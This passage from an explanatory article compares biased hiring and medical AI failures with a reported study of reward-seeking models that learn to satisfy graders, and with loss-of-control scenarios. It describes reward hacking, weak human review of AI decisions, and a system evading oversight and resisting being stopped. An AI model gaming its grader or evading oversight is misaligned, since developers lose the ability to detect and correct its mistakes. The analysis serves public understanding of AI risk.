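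This resembles a language model that guesses because tests reward guessing, but it may be harder to correct. A developer can expose the pneumonia model's mistake by adding X-rays in which the hospital doesn't predict the disease. An employer can do something similar for a hiring model by adding work samples marked without names. With a reward-seeking model, every new training example comes with a grader, so a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward still gets full marks. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that widening the training data alone may not remove the problem.

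The results apply only to the tasks tested. The models' tendency to follow the grader on coding style rose clearly on two of the four main coding tests, with mixed evidence on the other two. Because the copies had no safety training, the experiment doesn't measure how the public version of o3 behaved.

The hiring and medical cases show that human oversight does not reliably catch AI errors. In experiments, people usually followed biased hiring recommendations, and doctors accepted some wrong diagnoses from AI. Someone who approves the actions of a more capable AI agent is likely to make the same kind of mistake, whatever the agent's goals are. The agent may also act too quickly for anyone to review each step.

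The analogy doesn't extend to the likelihood of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues explain that loss of control would require a system that can evade oversight, carry out long plans and resist attempts to stop it. The system would also need a tendency to use those abilities harmfully and an environment that gave it the opportunity. A hiring model can discriminate without any of these, so finding more biased hiring tools would not be evidence that loss of control is near.

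The failures also differ in whether people can recover from them. Amazon could disband its team, and Google could take down its summaries of liver tests after the Guardian reported on them. Loss of control, by definition, would be extremely difficult or impossible to reverse, so developers might not be able to correct their mistake.
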